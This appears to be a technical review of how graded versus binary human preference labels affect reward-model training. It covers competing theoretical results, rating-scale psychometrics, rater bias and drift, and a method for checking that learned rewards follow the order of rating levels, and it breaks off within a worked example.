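Many of the experiments so far changed the loss along with the labels, so they can't isolate the effect of the extra levels. In theoretical work, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that graded comparisons never increase a standard measure of overfitting relative to binary ones. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that discarding the grades can make recovering a ranking exponentially faster. Both results can hold, despite the apparent conflict, because they rest on opposite assumptions about what a rater reveals by saying "better" rather than "slightly better".

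### Labels that average to the preference rate

Liu and colleagues code each comparison of A and B as a number Z between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that A is better, 0 means that B is better, and 0.5 is a tie. Let p be the share of the population that prefers A. Their only assumption about raters is that, for every pair and on every scale,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = p.$$

If raters are a random sample of the population and report their own preferences, the average binary label matches the share of people who prefer response A almost by definition. For graded labels, this match is a substantial assumption. On a scale with quarter steps, "slightly better" counts as 0.75, so raters have to use the phrase in a way that makes the average label equal that share. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer A, but raters would then be predicting a vote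 instead of reporting their own preference.

In support, they cite Francis Galton's 1907 article about a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But accurate guesses about an ox don't show that people can guess vote shares without bias.

The assumption is also doubtful because of how people ordinarily use phrases like "slightly better". In Whitfill and Slocum's example, nearly everyone prefers the answer without the spelling mistake, but most would call it only slightly better. If 99% prefer it and every rater says "slightly better", the average label is 0.75, so the learned reward difference is 1.10 instead of 4.60.

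### Why the scale doesn't matter with unlimited data

Liu and colleagues train with the soft-label loss from the previous section, using Z as the soft label. For a fixed reward difference Δ, this loss is linear in Z, so the average loss depends only on the average label. All scales that satisfy the assumption therefore have the same population loss (the average loss over unlimited data) and the same best reward model. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, the loss is lowest at Δ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 on every such scale.

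The same argument covers the hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair apart once the difference Δ reaches a chosen margin C. But for any p between 0.5 and 1, the average hinge loss is lowest at exactly Δ = C, so all scales give the same result and none can be used to recover the size of the true difference. Recovering reward differences therefore requires a suitable loss, such as the logistic loss, in addition to the assumption.

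### How finer labels reduce noise

With limited data, the spread of the labels matters too. Liu and colleagues show that raters can satisfy the assumption on any scale that runs from 0 to 1 by using only the nearest level on each side of p. For p = 0.8 on the scale 0, 0.5 and 1, raters would choose 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06.

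| Available labels | Labels the pair receives | Variance | Standard error of Δ after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 (20%), 1 (80%) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 (40%), 1 (60%) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The last column is the standard error of the average label divided by p(1 − p), the slope of σ at the true difference. About 38 three-level labels, or 6 five-level labels, estimate the difference as precisely as 100 binary ones.

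This gain is far larger than in the threshold model for single ratings, where 100 five-level ratings were worth about 128 binary ones when raters were evenly split. The difference arises because raters who use only the two nearest levels must already know the population's preference rate to within one step. The assumption doesn't require that knowledge, so raters with five levels could use only 0 and 1, and the variance would stay at 0.16.

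Binary labels have the highest variance that the assumption allows. Since a label Z lies between 0 and 1, Z² is never larger than Z, so a label with mean p has variance at most p − p², with equality only if every label is 0 or 1. A finer scale therefore helps only to the extent that raters use its middle levels.

Liu and colleagues' general proof converts each graded label to a binary one by tossing a weighted coin. A label of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The average label stays at p, so the binary labels satisfy the assumption too. Statistically, a binary label is then a graded label plus noise from the coin toss.

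Liu and colleagues measure the effect of this noise with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can match random plus and minus signs. The higher it is, the more easily the models can fit noise. A standard result is that, with high probability, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most twice this complexity plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. They prove that removing the coin toss never raises the complexity.

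The theorem doesn't quantify how much the complexity falls, and a smaller bound on overfitting doesn't guarantee a better model in any particular training run. The theorem also doesn't rank every five-level scale above every three-level scale. If raters with five levels used only the extremes while raters with three levels used the middle, the three-level labels would be less noisy.

### Binarising without the coin toss

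Developers usually binarise by recording every "slightly better" as "better", which breaks the assumption. Suppose 70% of raters say A is slightly better (a label of 0.75) and 30% say it is slightly worse (0.25). The average label is 0.6, which implies a reward difference of 0.41. After binarisation, the average is 0.7 and the implied difference is 0.85, more than twice as large. In the example with p = 0.8 and quarter steps, binarisation turns every label into 1, so no finite reward difference is large enough to fit the labels.

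In the 70–30 example, binarisation distorts the size of the difference but not the ranking. It only stretches the labels away from 0.5, by the same factor for every rater, so A is still ahead and a sample of raters is exactly as likely to put it ahead as before.

Liu and colleagues criticise Meta's Llama 3 team for a version of this practice. The team collected preference labels at four strengths, merged the top two and discarded the rest. Discarding weak preferences removes the labels that would have kept some reward differences small.

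### Experiments with simulated raters

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues simulated labels that satisfy their assumption. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to score about 77,000 pairs of answers, then converted each score difference into a preference rate by dividing it by 20/3 and applying σ. They chose this divisor so that the most common rates were between 0.6 and 0.7, because two public datasets contain many weak preferences.

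They used these rates to draw binary labels, three-level labels (0, 0.5 and 1) and five-level labels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), always choosing between the two levels nearest the rate. A fourth version used the exact rates. They trained two small language models as reward models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), five times on each kind of label. The table shows how often the trained models ranked pairs correctly on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

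| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rates | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On the same dataset, the kind of label changed scores by about half a point at most, with standard deviations between runs of 0.3 to 0.8 points. On RewardBench, going from two levels to three added about 3.5 points for both Llama and Gemma. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

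The jump from two to three levels may be largely due to how the simulation works. A pair with a rate of 0.65 receives a binary label for the worse answer 35% of the time. On the three-level scale, the two nearest levels are 0.5 and 1, so the pair receives a tie 70% of the time and a correct label 30% of the time, but never a wrong one. Simulated raters with three or five levels therefore never disagree about which answer is better, though real raters who split 65 to 35 on a binary question presumably would.

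That account may be incomplete, because three levels beat two by only 0.4 points on RewardBench when Liu and colleagues trained Llama with the hinge loss. The labelling model also led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, so any labels that reflect its scores more accurately should help on that benchmark.

Cross-entropy between the predicted and exact rates is a better measure than accuracy of how well a model learns the size of reward differences. It is lowest when the rates match. For Llama, it was 0.5711 after training on exact rates and 0.5736 after training on binary labels, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The gap was even smaller for Gemma. This is weak evidence that finer labels helped the models learn the size of the differences.

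A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Ties had a large effect on the scale of the rewards. For Gemma, the cross-entropy was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. The likely reason is that a tie pulls the reward difference towards 0, while every other label under the three-level sampling rule points to the answer that the labelling model preferred. Without ties, the labels never conflict, so reward differences can grow without limit, as they did for perfectly ordered data in earlier sections.

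The effect of ties on accuracy was smaller. On the same dataset, Gemma's accuracy rose from 93.6% without ties to 95.3% with half of the pairs tied. On RewardBench, including ties raised accuracy at some proportions and lowered it at others. Training on only ties failed completely, because a reward model can fit them all by giving every answer the same reward.

### When strength is only noise

Xu and colleagues start from a different model of raters. Their graded comparisons have no ties and take the values −K, …, −1, 1, …, K, where the sign shows which item won and the size shows by how much. For a pair with true reward difference Δ,

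$$P(Y=k) \propto \exp\big(\phi(\mathrm{sign}(k)\,\Delta) + \psi(k)\big).$$

The function φ increases with Δ and determines how often each item wins. If φ(Δ) = Δ/2, A wins with probability σ(Δ), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The function ψ determines how common each strength is and has the same value for k and −k.

To find out what strength reveals about Δ, consider only the comparisons that A wins. The term with φ is the same for all of them, so it cancels:

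$$P(Y=k \mid Y>0) = \frac{e^{\psi(k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\psi(j)}}.$$

Δ no longer appears, and the same is true when B wins. So in this model the reported strength is independent of both the true difference and the winner, and each graded comparison is a binary one multiplied by an unrelated random number.

This is a strange assumption for one of the paper's examples, the winning margins of basketball games. If it were true, the best team in the league would beat the worst team by no more, on average, than it would beat an equally good team, and when the worst team won, its average margin would be just as large.

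Xu and colleagues open with an example in which one user strongly prefers item 1 and another slightly prefers item 2. Binary votes are tied, while graded votes put item 1 ahead. Under their model, breaking the tie this way is no better than guessing, because the strong vote is no better evidence than the weak one.

### What the noise costs

Xu and colleagues rank items with a counting estimator. For two items, A and B, it averages the comparisons and puts A first if the average is positive. On binarised data, this is a majority vote. With more than two items, each item's score is the sum of the results of all its comparisons.

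Suppose 55% of people prefer A, and preference strengths of 1, 2 and 3 occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A graded comparison then has mean 0.17 and variance 3.47, and a binary one has mean 0.10 and variance 0.99. The mean is 0.091 standard deviations above zero for graded comparisons and 0.101 for binary ones. The normal approximation gives the following chances of ranking the items wrongly.

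| Comparisons | Adding up strengths | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.07% |

Both error rates fall exponentially as comparisons accumulate, but the majority vote's falls faster. Xu and colleagues prove that the ratio of the majority vote's error rate to the other goes to zero, and they prove the same for the share of wrongly ordered pairs in a ranking of many items.

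For close pairs, "exponentially faster" amounts to a modest saving in comparisons. Adding up strengths needs E[X²]/E[X]² times as many comparisons as a majority vote, where X is the strength. In the example, this ratio is 1.21. Xu and colleagues work out which distributions of strength make binarisation most useful. Their formulas imply that with three strengths the ratio is at most 1.33, or 1.26 if stronger preferences are never more common than weaker ones. Under that condition, binarising a scale like HelpSteer's would save at most about a fifth of the comparisons of close pairs.

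The theorem shows a flaw in adding up strengths, not in collecting them. Under this model, maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the data most probable, would use only the signs, so it would give the same answer for graded and binarised data.

This reflects a general rule that converting data can't add information, so the best method for graded data does at least as well as the best method for the same data after binarisation. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the rule assumes people make the same kinds of errors when they give scores as when they compare, and its experiments show that they don't. If asking people how strong their preference is makes them choose less carefully, collecting binary labels could be better than collecting graded ones and binarising them. Xu and colleagues don't model this possibility, because their binary data come from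 the graded answers.

### Tests on simulated data and film ratings

Xu and colleagues simulated data from their own model, with between 50 and 500 comparisons of each pair of 40 items. In every setting, binarised data recovered the ranking more accurately than graded data. The advantage was larger when strengths varied more relative to their average. These results confirm the algebra but can't test the model's assumption, because the data were generated from it.

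With only two items and few comparisons, graded data sometimes did better than binary data. This must come from how Xu and colleagues count ties. They count an even split as an error, and 50 binary votes on two equal items split evenly 11% of the time. Graded votes sum to exactly zero less often. If a coin toss settled the ties, no method could beat the majority vote at any sample size, since the strengths of the graded votes carry no information.

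They also used real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. For each pair of popular films, they took the difference between the two ratings from every user who had rated both, and dropped users who rated them equally. They then held out 30% of the users and predicted which film that group would prefer, using either the sum of the other 70%'s rating differences or their majority vote. The majority vote was more accurate, with a p-value of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷⁷. This p-value shows that the advantage is consistent across many film pairs, but not how large it is.

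The test also favours the majority vote because it scores only the direction of each held-out preference. Suppose 60% of users rate film A one star higher and 40% rate film B three stars higher. The majority vote picks A, which matches the preference of 60% of new users. The sum of the rating differences picks B, which matches the preference of 40% but has the higher average rating by 0.6 stars. If those stars measure how much people enjoy a film, a policy that maximises expected reward should recommend B.

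Xu and colleagues motivate the model by showing that large differences are rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and AI-generated ratings of chatbot answers. But a threshold model also predicts this pattern if most pairs are close, so the pattern isn't evidence that strength is independent of the true difference.

### Which assumption fits real raters?

| | Liu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
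|---|---|---|
| What strength reveals | How many people prefer the answer | Nothing about the pair |
| How binary labels arise | As if by a coin toss weighted by the graded label | Dropping the strength |
| Estimator | A reward model trained with soft labels | Adding up comparisons |
| Target | Reward differences | A ranking |

Afsharrad and colleagues use thresholds on reward differences, a third possibility that agrees with neither paper. Consider a scale with the levels "much worse", "slightly worse", "slightly better" and "much better", coded −2, −1, 1 and 2, and suppose all four are equally likely when two answers are equally good. If strength follows a threshold model, then for nearly equal answers, adding up 82 graded comparisons is as informative as a majority vote of 100. If it follows Xu's model, we need to add up 111 graded comparisons to match that vote. Ratings of equally good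 answers have the same distribution under both models, so we can't use them to tell which model is right.

Threshold models also conflict with Liu's assumption. With three levels, thresholds at −1 and 1, and a true reward difference of 2, raters say "better" 73% of the time, "tie" 22% and "worse" 5%. Scoring these as 1, 0.5 and 0 gives an average label of 0.84. In a forced choice, 88% would prefer the better answer, so training on the graded labels would give a difference of 1.67 instead of 2. Liu and colleagues reject a similar model of ties because someone has to tune its threshold, and more levels would need more thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid that objection by learning the thresholds during training.

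The choice of target matters most for pairs with similar true rewards. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains that moderate errors in learned rewards rarely reverse a pair whose true rewards are far apart. If most pairs are far apart, learning the ranking therefore takes much less precision than learning the reward differences. In a simulation, replacing the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order made the learned ranking much more accurate when data were scarce, but the advantage shrank with more data.

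An experiment could distinguish between the three models by having many raters judge the same pairs, with a random half of the raters giving binary labels and the rest giving graded ones. Liu's assumption predicts that the average graded label for each pair equals the share of binary votes for A. Xu's model predicts that "much better" is equally common among supporters of either answer, however lopsided the vote. With the four-level scale above and an 80–20 vote, Xu's model predicts that half of each side would choose "much better", while the threshold model predicts 71% of the majority and 38% of the minority.

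Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. This may be weaker evidence against Xu's model than it seems, because if the correlation covers direction (which response wins) as well as size, most of it could come from direction alone. Suppose two measures always agree on the winner but their sizes are unrelated. If sizes of 1, 2 and 3 occur in the ratio 3:2:1 in both measures, whichever response wins, the correlation is still 0.83. The correlation between the absolute sizes would be more useful.

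The analysis should also allow for differences between raters. If some people say "much better" about everything, strength will look like noise in the pooled data even if each person uses the words consistently. *ResponseRank* deals with this by comparing strengths only within a group, such as the answers of a single annotator. The analysis could take the same approach here by checking whether each rater says "much better" more often about pairs that other raters agree on.

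## How many levels can human raters use reliably?

A finer scale helps only if raters can tell its levels apart and use them consistently. Psychologists have studied this since the 1920s, mostly with questionnaires, and have often settled on about seven levels. Reward learning is a harder case because it pools labels from many people and often has only one label per item.

### Where the gains level off in surveys

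Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one with 101, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

The table shows some of the results. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions. Discriminating power is a t statistic for the difference in scores between the third of people with the best overall opinion of the place and the third with the worst. The last column gives people's average rating, from 0 to 100, of how adequately the scale let them express their feelings.

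| Levels | Test–retest reliability | Discriminating power | Expresses feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 18.6 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23.0 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 levels and say the popularity of five-level scales is less justified. Their tests don't support the second claim, since five levels did not differ significantly from any longer scale in reliability or discriminating power. The evidence against two and three levels is stronger, because both were significantly less reliable than scales with 6 to 10 levels. Adding a middle level to a two-level scale didn't improve reliability, which dropped slightly, although the drop could be chance.

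Later studies broadly agree about short scales. For *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), Simms and colleagues gave a 44-question personality test to more than 1,300 people in six groups. Five groups each answered it on two neighbouring scale lengths (2 and 3 levels, 4 and 5, and so on), and the sixth used a slider twice. Precision was lower with two to five levels than with six, and neither more levels nor the slider improved it further. But short scales did not show the same drop in predicting outside criteria. In *Strongly agree* (2019), a University at Buffalo press release about the study, Simms says the slider gives "an appearance of precision" that doesn't match the distinctions people make. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) recommend between four and seven levels.

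The main dissent comes from Yang, Sung and Chou (2026). In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, they tested ten rating formats on 3,434 Taiwanese school students, using 60 questions about career interests. Averaged over six kinds of interest, reliability was 0.72 with five levels, 0.80 with seven and 0.83 with nine. It stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 up to 20 levels, then rose to 0.87 with 101 levels and 0.88 with a slider. They estimate that gains slow down at 7.6 levels. They also argue that earlier studies underestimated sliders by grouping slider answers into categories before analysing them.

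The jump in reliability from five to seven levels looks too large for the extra levels to explain. In Yang and colleagues' simulation of an 11-question test, even going from three levels to seven raised reliability only from 0.81 to 0.85. Practice may have contributed, because the same students answered the same questions on five, seven and nine levels in one session. Different school classes used the 9-level scale and the slider, so differences between the students may explain some of the gap between those two.

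The surveys reasonably support five to seven levels, but their reliability figures don't apply directly to reward learning, because a questionnaire measures differences between people and a reward model has to learn differences between items. Someone who habitually gives high scores will do so again three weeks later, which raises test–retest reliability without adding any information about the item being rated. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites estimates that such habits account for up to 25% of the variability in scores, and a finding that they account for more of it on a six-level scale than on a four-level one.

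### What happened when people rated robots

In White and colleagues' user study of RbRL, 20 people with no experience of the task taught simulated robots by judging clips of one or two seconds. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. They gave about 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 preferences a minute.

Participants gave more ratings than preferences per minute, but each preference involves two clips, so they got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. They found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally. The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences, or better.

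Because the study used two levels throughout, it can't show how much longer raters take with a finer scale. Preston and Colman asked respondents to score scales from 0 to 100 for being quick to use. Scales with three levels scored 86.8, those with seven scored 83.5 and those with 101 scored 70.6, which suggests that going from three levels to seven adds little time.

Kharyal and colleagues let people choose the number of levels. Eight participants rated stored clips of Reacher (the simulated arm), Hopper (a one-legged robot), or both. They could skip clips, and could add a level below the lowest if they saw something worse. They used between 4 and 12 levels. The averages, 6.2 for Reacher and 6.6 for Hopper, are close to the survey plateau.

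Raters used those levels very unevenly, and some levels contained only a single clip. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the robot's built-in reward. These differences are not necessarily errors, since Reacher raters had instructions to prefer slow, controlled movement and may have weighed it differently from the built-in reward.

Reward models trained on these ratings still worked. With R4, the final return was −27.7 on Reacher and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with −44.6 and 724 for RbRL. But Kharyal and colleagues trained separate reward models for each participant, so a "6" didn't have to mean the same thing to different participants, whereas developers of language models normally pool labels from many raters.

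Letting people choose their own rating scale may make their ratings more reliable. In the questionnaire study *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, scales with six and eleven levels were more reliable when respondents had chosen them, but choice made little difference for four-level scales.

### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose six answers have true qualities from 1 to 6, and two raters judge them on a three-level scale.

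| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | bad | bad | neutral | neutral | good | good |
| Lenient rater | neutral | neutral | good | good | good | good |

Both raters are perfectly consistent, and every answer a rater calls "good" is better than every answer that same rater calls "neutral". But in the pooled data, "neutral" covers qualities 1 to 4 and "good" covers 3 to 6. If the strict rater judges the answer of quality 4 and the lenient rater judges the answer of quality 3, the worse answer gets the higher label.

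Pooling raters also shrinks the learned reward differences. In the threshold model, suppose the cut between neutral and good is at −2 for the lenient rater and 2 for the strict one, and two answers have rewards of −1 and 1. The lenient rater calls them good 73% and 95% of the time, and the strict rater 5% and 27%. The pooled rates are 39% and 61%. A model with one shared cut estimates a reward difference of 0.90 from these rates, less than half the true difference of 2.

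Human raters can use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements on a scale from 1 to 5, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time, which is close to using a good-or-bad scale.

The direct remedy is to estimate separate thresholds for each rater along with the rewards. In the example above, this recovers the difference of 2. It works only if raters judge some of the same items, or if developers assign items at random. If the strict rater sees only code and the lenient one sees only poems, developers can't tell from the ratings whether the rater is harsh or the code is bad. Subtracting each rater's average score has the same weakness. Separate thresholds also require more data, since a five-level scale has four thresholds per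 rater. For people who have rated only a few items, it is sensible to pull the estimates towards the average rater's thresholds.

Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a rater's strictness applies to both answers and cancels out. In the aesthetic study, the correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. But raters still differ in how large a difference must be before they report it. Some annotators never declared a tie, while one declared a tie in 26% of comparisons. Graded comparisons have several such thresholds, which may also need to be set separately for each rater.

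### Standards that move

A rater's cutoffs between levels can also shift during a session. White and colleagues name attention span and fatigue as likely causes. Kharyal and colleagues cite research on response shift, the tendency of people to adjust their internal standards over time.

Drift in a rater's standard does the most harm when the items being rated also change, as when a robot learns from its ratings and produces better clips over time. If the clips improve by one unit of reward while the rater's cutoff for "good" also rises by one unit, the share of "good" ratings stays the same. The reward model then learns that the later clips are no better than the early ones.

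Showing clips in random order prevents this for stored data, but not for a robot that is still learning, because the later clips don't exist yet. In that case, the developer can have the rater score a few old clips again. If the ratings have fallen, the size of the drop measures the drift, and the model can use different thresholds for different parts of the session.

### Levels that raters hardly use

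A level's boundary is hard to estimate precisely when the level has few ratings. If 100 clips have the same reward and a rater puts 20 of them on the top level, the standard error of the top threshold is about 0.25. If the rater puts only one clip there, the standard error is about 1, which is as large as the reward gaps between many items.

R4 is exposed to this in a different way. It samples one clip per level at each training step, so a clip that is the only one at its level appears in every step. If the rater pressed the wrong key for that clip, the mistake gets as much weight as a whole level of correct ratings.

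On long questionnaires, respondents often leave some levels unused or confuse them with others. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* reports that an analysis of a large bank of health questions found four to six levels best, and that analysts typically had to merge some levels when there were more than six. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* found that respondents couldn't reliably distinguish several low and middle levels on a seven-level scale.

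Written descriptions of each level, called anchors, give raters a reason to use every level and to use it the same way as other raters. They also limit how many levels are practical. *A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version* suggests that seven-level scales with a label for every level are rare because suitable adjectives are hard to find. Preston and Colman labelled only the two ends of their scales, so their results don't show that people can agree on what seven levels mean. Kharyal and colleagues described four grades of behaviour for each robot, and their participants made up the remaining two or three levels.

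The right number of levels also depends on what raters are judging. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) started from a five-level scale for how closely a chatbot's reply matched the style of a human one. Pilot raters found it more confusing than the same scale for content, so the final version had three levels for style, five for content and two for whether a reply was reasonable. *Does the Number of Response Categories Impact Validity Evidence in Self-Report Measures?* (2024), a review of inconsistent findings, recommends trying out the wording on a few raters and asking how they understood each level, which takes little effort.

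### Inattention changes the proportions

Suppose 10% of comparisons are random clicks. A pair that attentive raters would split 80 to 20 then splits 77 to 23, and the implied reward difference falls from 1.39 to 1.21. A pair they would split 99 to 1 splits 94 to 6, and the difference falls from 4.60 to 2.77. Random clicking therefore shrinks large differences much more than small ones. Attention checks and searches for long runs of identical answers catch some of it.

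Raters who try hard can still miss things, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the reward difference a careful rater would see, β is how much of it the rater notices, and η is a bias towards one option. An even split can mean that two answers are equally good (Δ near 0) or that the difference is hard to spot (β near 0), and we can't tell which from comparison data alone.

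If β varies between pairs, the learned order can be wrong even when most people prefer the better item in every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's merits are easy to overlook. People prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by total wins. B's win rates add up to 0.45 + 0.73 = 1.18 and A's to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, so the model wrongly ranks B first.

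Xing looked for traces of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The wins differed from what any single score per model could explain by more than chance allows (p = 0.008), but the difference was tiny. This is only mildly reassuring, because votes could fit a single score even if raters overlooked the same flaw in every comparison.

Xing also analysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, where the true difference is known. The effect of a given difference on choices varied sixfold between people. Response times fell from 2.2 seconds for equal bars to 1.4 for the largest difference, so they helped indicate the size of the gap, which a single binary choice did not. Annotation software usually records these times, but they are weak evidence for any one pair, and a quick answer may also come from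 someone who isn't reading.

### What repeated ratings can and can't fix

Averaging several ratings of the same item reduces random error, and using different raters also reduces the error from differences in strictness. Suppose raters' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 levels, and each rating has a further random error of 0.7. A single rating is then typically off by about 0.86 levels. Averaging four ratings by the same person reduces this to 0.61, and more ratings by that person can't bring it below 0.5. Averaging one rating from each of four people reduces it to 0.43.

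Collecting more ratings can also make up for using fewer levels. In Yang and colleagues' simulated 11-question test, nine levels gave a reliability of 0.851 and three levels gave 0.810. The standard formula relating reliability to test length implies that about a third more three-level questions would close that gap. If raters find seven or nine levels confusing or take much longer to use them, a developer may do better to buy extra coarse ratings, although these won't reveal a flaw that all raters miss.

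### How consistent are people who judge language models?

*TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. Such percentages can't show how many levels to use, because two people choosing at random agree half the time with two levels and a fifth of the time with five. A better test is whether the extra levels add stable information.

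In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers on a five-level scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", and ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% for the 46 pairs they had first called "much better" and 59% for the 29 they had called "slightly better". Xu and colleagues assume that the strength of a preference reveals nothing about the pair, in which case the two figures should be about equal. The 15-point difference suggests that strength does reveal something, but its standard error is about 11 points.

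*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared rating formats directly. After a week, annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.73 for binary choices and 0.76 for a five-level scale. With five annotators per format, that difference is weak evidence that the five-level scale is more reliable.

Training results also lean towards more levels. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that five-level toxicity ratings reduced a model's toxicity by 0.242, three-level ratings by 0.225 and binary ones by 0.198. The reported p-values are odd because they are practically the same for five levels against three (0.0140) and five against two (0.0141), even though the second difference is more than twice as large.

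*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a stronger design, in which twelve graduate students scored all 150 items on each of three scales in random order. Human scores matched those of language models best on the scale from 0 to 5. But raters could give fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of numbers but not the number of levels.

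## How can one check that learned rewards follow the order of the ratings?

Even if raters use five levels consistently, the reward model may fail to separate two of them. Common tests can't detect this, because they measure only whether a model prefers the better answer of a pair or separates good answers from the rest. Testing every pair of levels requires held-out items with graded ratings, so developers should keep those ratings even when they train on binary labels.

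### A check for every pair of levels

The first step is to count the held-out items at each level. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains language models to ask research questions, annotators used a scale from 1 to 5, but over 85% of their ratings were 1s or 5s. If a set of 200 items had 85 at each end and 10 at each middle level, only 300 of the 12,625 pairs from different levels would compare two middle levels. An average over all pairs would therefore barely change if the model ordered the middle levels backwards.

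Next, for each pair of levels, one can subtract the reward of every lower-rated item from that of every higher-rated one. The median, interquartile range and concordance summarise these differences. Concordance is the share of differences above zero (counting each zero as half). Order consistency means a concordance of 100% for every pair of levels.

If training compared only answers to the same prompt, the rewards for each prompt include an arbitrary constant, so only differences within a prompt are meaningful. For example, a model might score a good answer 0.3 and a bad one −1 for one prompt, and a good answer 5 and a bad one 4 for another. It orders both pairs correctly, but pooling the four answers gives a concordance of 75%, because the first good answer scores below the second bad one. Pooling can also overstate a model's accuracy. If easy prompts mostly get good answers and hard prompts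 mostly get bad ones, a model whose scores depend only on the prompt's difficulty will do well on pooled data but no better than chance within prompts. The held-out set therefore needs several answers per prompt, with different ratings.

Ratings from different people may not be comparable, as Kharyal and colleagues warn about the raw ratings they released from their user study. With such data, one can calculate the concordance for each rater separately and average the results.

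Treating the differences as independent overstates the precision of the concordance. With 100 bad and 100 neutral items, there are 10,000 differences, which would give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for a concordance near 50%. The correct figure is 4.1 points even if all 200 items are independent, and answers to the same prompt usually aren't. To get a 95% interval, one can draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each drawn prompt, recalculate the concordance, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results. If a few raters supplied most of the ratings, it makes sense to resample raters in the same way. To compare two models, one can calculate the difference between their concordances in each resample, because both score the same items.

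Unlike concordance, the median difference depends on the units of the reward. Dividing each model's differences by the standard deviation of its rewards on the same held-out items puts the models on a common scale. If rewards have meaning only within prompts, this requires first subtracting each prompt's average reward. Afsharrad and colleagues compared raw error margins without such a step.

### Two models that a binary test ranks the wrong way round

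Here are the rewards that two models give to the same nine items.

| Level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | −1.2, −0.4, 0.1 | −0.9, −0.6, −0.3 |
| Neutral | −0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | −1.0, −0.5, −0.4 |
| Good | 0.6, 1.4, 2.0 | 0.9, 1.3, 1.7 |

A binary test merges the bad and neutral items into one group, then measures how often a good item scores higher than an item from the merged group. For two groups, concordance is the same as the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of binary classifiers. Model B looks slightly better on this test because it gets all 18 pairs right. Model A gets 17, because it gives one neutral item 0.9 and one good item 0.6.

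The full check gives the opposite impression. The brackets show the middle half of the differences.

| Levels compared | A: median difference | A: concordance | B: median difference | B: concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral minus bad | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.3) | 8/9 | −0.1 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 4/9 |
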